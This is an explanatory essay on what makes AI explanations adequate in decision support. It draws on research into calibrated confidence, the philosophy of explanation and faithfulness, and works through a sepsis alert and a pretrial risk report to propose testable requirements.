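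Another option is to show the AI's confidence in each answer. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%. In a skin cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that calibrated uncertainty helped people adjust their reliance when it appeared as a frequency, such as "8 out of 10", but that showing it was not enough by itself.

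*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared showing students an AI's confidence with showing them an explanation. The students solved puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. On visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, while those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The differences between the types of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), with only 20 students in each group. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

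The order reversed on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. The explanation group got 72.5% of the questions right overall, more than the AI's 60% and significantly more than any other group.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two reasons. An explanation in words suits a verbal argument better than a visual pattern, and the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions. A student could check the argument against the question, but could not tell from a probability of 99% that the AI was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve joint performance only when they help a person verify the advice. Its review found cases where people given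 explanations seemed to do better than either the AI or people alone, but people given recommendations and confidence scores without explanations had done so too.

A hospital could show a doctor how often sepsis alerts had been right for similar patients, since it usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis. Courts can't easily do the same for risk scores, because they never learn what detained defendants would have done if released. If judges detain the people who seem most dangerous, courts will mostly have outcomes for people who seemed less dangerous.

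Information about reliability also does little to help a defendant contest a decision. The risk score might be right for 90% of men with a pending charge, but knowing that wouldn't help the 21-year-old discover that the charge on his record belongs to someone else.

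## What would make an explanation adequate?

The doctor with the sepsis alert and the man with someone else's charge on his record need different things from an explanation. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what makes an explanation good for much longer than AI researchers have, and their accounts help turn these needs into testable requirements.

### Three accounts of explanation

Miller (2017) reviewed this older research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, not just why it happened.

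The answer depends on which alternative the alert is being compared with. Suppose the two-sign sepsis model, which sends an alert when the risk is above 50%, sends one for a patient over 70 whose high lactate result has just arrived. If a clinician asks why there is an alert now when there was none an hour ago, the answer is her lactate, because her risk was 20% before the result came back. If the clinician asks why there is an alert for her but not for the 60-year-old man in the next bed, who also has high lactate, the answer is her age, because his risk is only 30%. An explanation that names only lactate answers the first question but not the second.

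Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different, by citing conditions whose change would change the result. Such an explanation may hold only within limits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out. Hooke's law, for example, relates the force in a spring to how far you stretch it, but it stops working if you stretch the spring until it breaks. On this view, an explanation is deeper if it answers more "what if" questions about the same result. Newton's theory is deeper than Galileo's law, which gives the speed of an object falling near the ground, because it also gives the speed if the object fell from far above the earth or if the earth were heavier.

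Answers to "what if" questions about a model may not hold for the patient. *Explainable AI in healthcare* argues that explanation methods describe models well, but that many people want causal explanations, which these methods often can't give.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) hold that an explanation is good if it lets a particular audience draw the conclusions it needs for a particular purpose. They discuss a model that predicts whether patients with severe brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. It was right for 88% of the patients in an external test. The model is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, which neuroscientists can easily compare with earlier research.

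The model's nine weights are less useful to a doctor deciding whether to use it in a hospital with different patients. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect activity in a brain network that the model relies on, and nobody knows whether they would spoil its predictions. Another doctor may have a blood test result that also predicts recovery. If the test and the model reflect the same brain process, their agreement adds little, but the weights don't show whether they do. So even a model that people can read may lack an adequate explanation for some purposes.

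### Where the accounts conflict

Miller finds that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of many. On Woodward's account, explanations are better when they answer more questions, which tends to make them longer. More detail isn't always better, though. "Smoking causes lung cancer" covers most cases of the disease, while naming one chemical in the smoke covers only some. But a defendant looking for a mistake in his file needs to see every entry.

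Miller also concludes that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. That seems right when the doctor wants to know why an alert went off. But to decide whether to act on it, she also needs to know how often such alerts are right.

A different problem with Nyrup and Robinson's account is that a bad purpose can make a bad explanation count as good. They imagine that a family who believe in astrology ask why a model predicts that their relative won't wake from a coma. If the only purpose is to help the family tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars counts as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this and reply that people should then argue openly about the purpose.

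Courts need to debate what explanations are for. In the British experiment on unfavourable rulings, the general account of the AI was a good explanation if the purpose was to reduce appeals, but a poor one for getting wrong rulings corrected.

### When is it acceptable to simplify?

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists use false simplifications all the time. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, but it still explains how pressure depends on volume and temperature because the interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature.

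A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution shows how a simplification can go wrong. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms. Under a test that Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a simplification may distort only factors that make no difference to what we are explaining.

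We can apply this test to LIME's explanation of the sepsis patient. When LIME gives all four versions of the patient equal weight, its simple model starts at 2.5% and adds 35 points for high lactate and 25 for age.

| Patient | Sepsis model's risk | LIME's simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10% | 2.5% |
| Over 70 only | 20% | 27.5% |
| High lactate only | 30% | 37.5% |
| Both signs | 70% | 62.5% |

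All four of LIME's numbers are wrong. But if the hospital sends alerts above 50%, LIME's model still predicts every alert correctly, and it implies, also correctly, that removing either sign would stop this patient's alert. If the hospital sends alerts above 25%, LIME's model implies that she would get one even with normal lactate, but the sepsis model would not send one. Whether the simplification is misleading therefore depends on the hospital's alert threshold. Sullivan finds that failures of this kind are common in feature attributions and counterfactual explanations.

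### Seven requirements and how to test them

An explanation needs a stated question and a stated recipient. *In Terms of Explainability* includes both in its definition of an explanation, which is information that helps a member of a target group understand a particular thing, in a particular context and for a particular goal. To test an explanation, a hospital could ask several doctors to write down the question it answers, in the form "why this rather than that?" If they write different questions, the explanation fails.

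An explanation's claims about the model should be faithful within a stated range. Jacovi and Goldberg asked when an explanation is faithful enough. The range matters for the same reason it does in Hooke's law, which holds only until the spring is stretched too far. The test is to change the inputs within that range, run the model again and compare the results with the claim. The claim "High lactate raises this patient's risk by 35 points" fails this test because 35 is only an average.

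An explanation should also give information that the output doesn't. Günther and colleagues ask whether it rules out any model behaviour that the prediction alone leaves open. A rough version of their test is to write down two models that give the same output for the patient, but for which the doctor's question has different answers, and check whether the explanation distinguishes them. The placebo explanation in the antidepressant trial, which mentioned only diagnosis codes, would fail this test.

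Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that seems to make this requirement pointless. Software usually calculates an explanation from the model's input and output, so the explanation can't improve the decisions of someone who already has both, knows exactly how they relate to the disease and reasons perfectly. It could teach her a lot about the model but nothing new about the patient. Real doctors don't reason perfectly, so an explanation can still help them use information they already had. But how much it helps depends on the doctor, so researchers can't learn this from the explanation alone.

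The recipient should learn what the model leaves out and how reliable it is in similar cases. Nyrup and Robinson describe a team that built and introduced a sepsis detection tool. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. One could test an explanation by asking users to name relevant facts the model ignores and to estimate how often it is right. The explanation fails if, for example, a judge wrongly thinks a score reflects the defendant's new job.

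An explanation also helps more if it lets people check the advice in the time they have. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, illustrates this with a maze. A person has to solve the maze to check an AI's claim that there is a way out, unless the AI also draws the route, which she can trace with a finger. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people with AI did better than people alone or AI alone. In the other 24, which include results on pretrial detention and sepsis treatment, explanations never clearly had this effect.

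However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the five successes involved mazes and question answering. Researchers could test an explanation on a ward by planting errors in the advice and giving doctors only their usual time to assess it. The explanation fails if doctors catch no more errors with it than without it.

For decision support, an explanation should lead to better decisions, including when the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest first estimating how much anyone could gain. In their example, a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't and 0.5 for doing none. Using hospital data, they estimated that making the best use of all the information about each patient would raise her average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the average she could get by treating everyone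 alike. LIME and SHAP explanations on their own contained much less useful information than the full patient information, and less than examples of similar patients.

Researchers then need to measure how much an explanation improves people's decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. A good test therefore compares the explanation with a dummy, such as random highlighting, and includes cases where the advice is wrong. An explanation fails if it does no better than the dummy, or if it leads people to accept right and wrong advice alike.

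Finally, an explanation should give the recipient grounds to act or to raise a challenge. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful counterfactual is useless to someone who can't act on it. In interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that the clinicians cared most about how to use and act on the output, while the experts focused more on technical details and performance figures. One test is to put a false entry in a record and see whether the recipient takes a step that would correct it.

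*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* summarises a shorter list of requirements from a 2026 article for radiologists: technical robustness, adaptation to the user, and a match between the explanation and the clinical task. None of these would ensure that a patient or defendant could challenge the result.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether explanations improve decisions, and Guo and colleagues say it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, but make an exception for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

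The maze example supports this exception. If the route leads out, it doesn't matter how the AI found it, even if the AI guessed that there was a way out and looked for the route afterwards. But the route is evidence only about the maze, and any claim that an explanation includes about the AI still has to be accurate.

A doctor who reads "the patient's lactate is 4.2" needs only the laboratory result to be correct. If she reads "the alert went off because of the patient's lactate", she has been told something about the model, and she may dismiss the alert if she discovers that the laboratory mixed up the samples. If falling blood pressure actually triggered the alert, the unfaithful explanation has led her to ignore a patient who may have sepsis.

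The exception therefore covers only people who can check the answer itself, such as a radiologist looking at a bleed marked on a scan. A judge can't check whether a defendant will commit a crime next month, and a defendant challenging a score needs to know what actually produced it.

People may also want both kinds of information. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study of software that identifies fake reviews. Participants wanted to know why the software had called a review fake and why the review was fake. The paper proposes judging explanations on both, which it calls "model-fit" and "world-fit".

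Some of the other requirements have exceptions too. Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's requirement that an explanation let people check the advice. A warning that the model is unreliable for patients like this one doesn't help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it may rightly lead her to rely on her own judgment. An explanation can also be adequate without improving a decision, as when a defendant sees his full record, finds it correct and decides not to appeal.

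That leaves three requirements that seem necessary for everyone. An explanation has to answer a specific question for a specific person, add something to the output, and make only claims that are true within its stated limits. How much the other requirements matter depends on what the person has to do next.

### A better sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital uses the two-sign model and shows its output as a score out of 100, with an alert above 50. In the common SHAP format, the doctor would see something like this:

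> Sepsis alert. Score: 70. Main contributors: high lactate +35, age over 70 +25.

| Requirement | Does the alert meet it? |
|---|---|
| Question and recipient | No. The numbers compare her with a patient who has neither sign, but the alert doesn't mention this |
| Faithfulness within a range | Only as averages, and the alert gives no range |
| Adds to the output | A little |
| Omissions and reliability | No |
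| Checkable in time | Partly. The doctor can look up the lactate result |
| Better decisions | Unknown without a trial |
| Grounds for action | No |

A different model could give this patient the same SHAP values, 35 and 25. Suppose it gives a score of 65 for high lactate alone, 55 for age alone, 10 for neither and 70 for both. Removing either sign alone would leave that model's alert in place, but would stop the alert in the hospital's model. Because the display is the same for both, a doctor who suspects a laboratory mix-up can't tell whether the alert depends on the lactate result.

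A better alert, with invented times and figures, might be:

> This 2:15 p.m. sepsis alert is for the doctor or nurse treating this patient. The score rose from 20 to 70 when the lactate result from 1:30 p.m. (4.2) arrived. With a normal result, there would be no alert. The score uses only lactate and age, not temperature, blood pressure or signs of infection. Of the last 50 patients here with this alert, 10 had sepsis. Check that the sample is from this patient. Look for infection and for other causes of high lactate, such as a recent seizure. If you suspect sepsis, start the sepsis protocol without waiting for a repeat test.

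The hospital can make sure the "why now" line is faithful by running the model on the record with and without the new result. The line covers only that change, so the doctor shouldn't use it to guess the score for a slightly lower lactate. A real model has many more inputs, and several results may arrive together. It would then be safer to report their combined effect than to divide the rise between them.

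The figure of 10 in 50 shows the doctor that the alert is probably false but still worth a quick look. The figure is rough, since the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. It could also do harm, because a doctor who knows that most alerts are false may ignore a true one. The hospital would have to compare the two versions in practice to find out which leads to better care.

The better alert may also be too long for a busy ward. The hospital could teach staff the parts that never change, such as which inputs the model uses, and show only the rest in the alert. The sepsis team that Nyrup and Robinson describe had two specially trained nurses who monitored the tool and translated its output into actions for the doctors. Unlike a written alert, such a nurse could answer a doctor's questions. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) now describe explanation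 as an interaction rather than a transfer of information.

### A better pretrial report

For the 21-year-old man, the main part of a Public Safety Assessment report might look like this:

> New arrest: 5 out of 6. Recommendation: cash bail.
>
> Under 23: yes. Pending charge: yes. Misdemeanour conviction: yes. Missed court dates: 1.

This is already better than the usual sepsis alert, because anyone with the published tables can repeat the calculation.

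But the report doesn't show where the pending charge came from, how much it matters, how often people with a 5 are arrested again, or what he should do about a mistake. A better version, again with invented details and figures, might be:

> This explanation is for the defendant, his lawyer and the judge. The county recommends cash bail instead of release on a signature because the defendant's score for a new arrest is 5, and it recommends cash bail for scores of 5 or more. His score is based on 7 points: 2 for being under 23, 3 for a pending charge, 1 for a misdemeanour conviction and 1 for a missed court date. The pending charge is case 1187, filed on 3 March, which the clerk matched to him by name only. Without it, his score would be 3 and the county would not recommend bail. Of 200 people the county released with a score of 5, police arrested 70 again before trial, compared with 40 of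 200 with a score of 3. The county has no such results for people it detained. The score ignores work, family support and medical treatment. If an entry is wrong, the defendant can tell his lawyer or the clerk. The clerk will recalculate the score, and a judge will review the bail decision within one day.

The man now has a case number and a date to dispute, and he can see that a fingerprint check might clear him. The judge can see that most people with a 5 were not arrested again, and that she has to consider his new job separately.

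This report is much longer than the sepsis alert because its readers have a different task. The doctor needs one or two facts that lead quickly to an examination or a test, and what she finds can correct any mistake the model made. The defendant needs every entry and its source, before the hearing if possible, and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

Even the better report doesn't justify the decision. The county should publish its reasons for counting an unproven charge and for recommending bail at a 35% chance of arrest. The judge should record her own reasons, including whether she would have set bail even with a score of 3.

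A doctor can also act on clues that a judge should not use. If patients from one ward developed sepsis more often, a doctor could reasonably examine them sooner without knowing why, and a healthy patient would lose only a few minutes. If people from one neighbourhood were arrested more often, a judge who jailed a man for living there would be punishing him for what his neighbours did, even if the prediction were accurate. The man and the public can object to such a reason only if the court discloses it.
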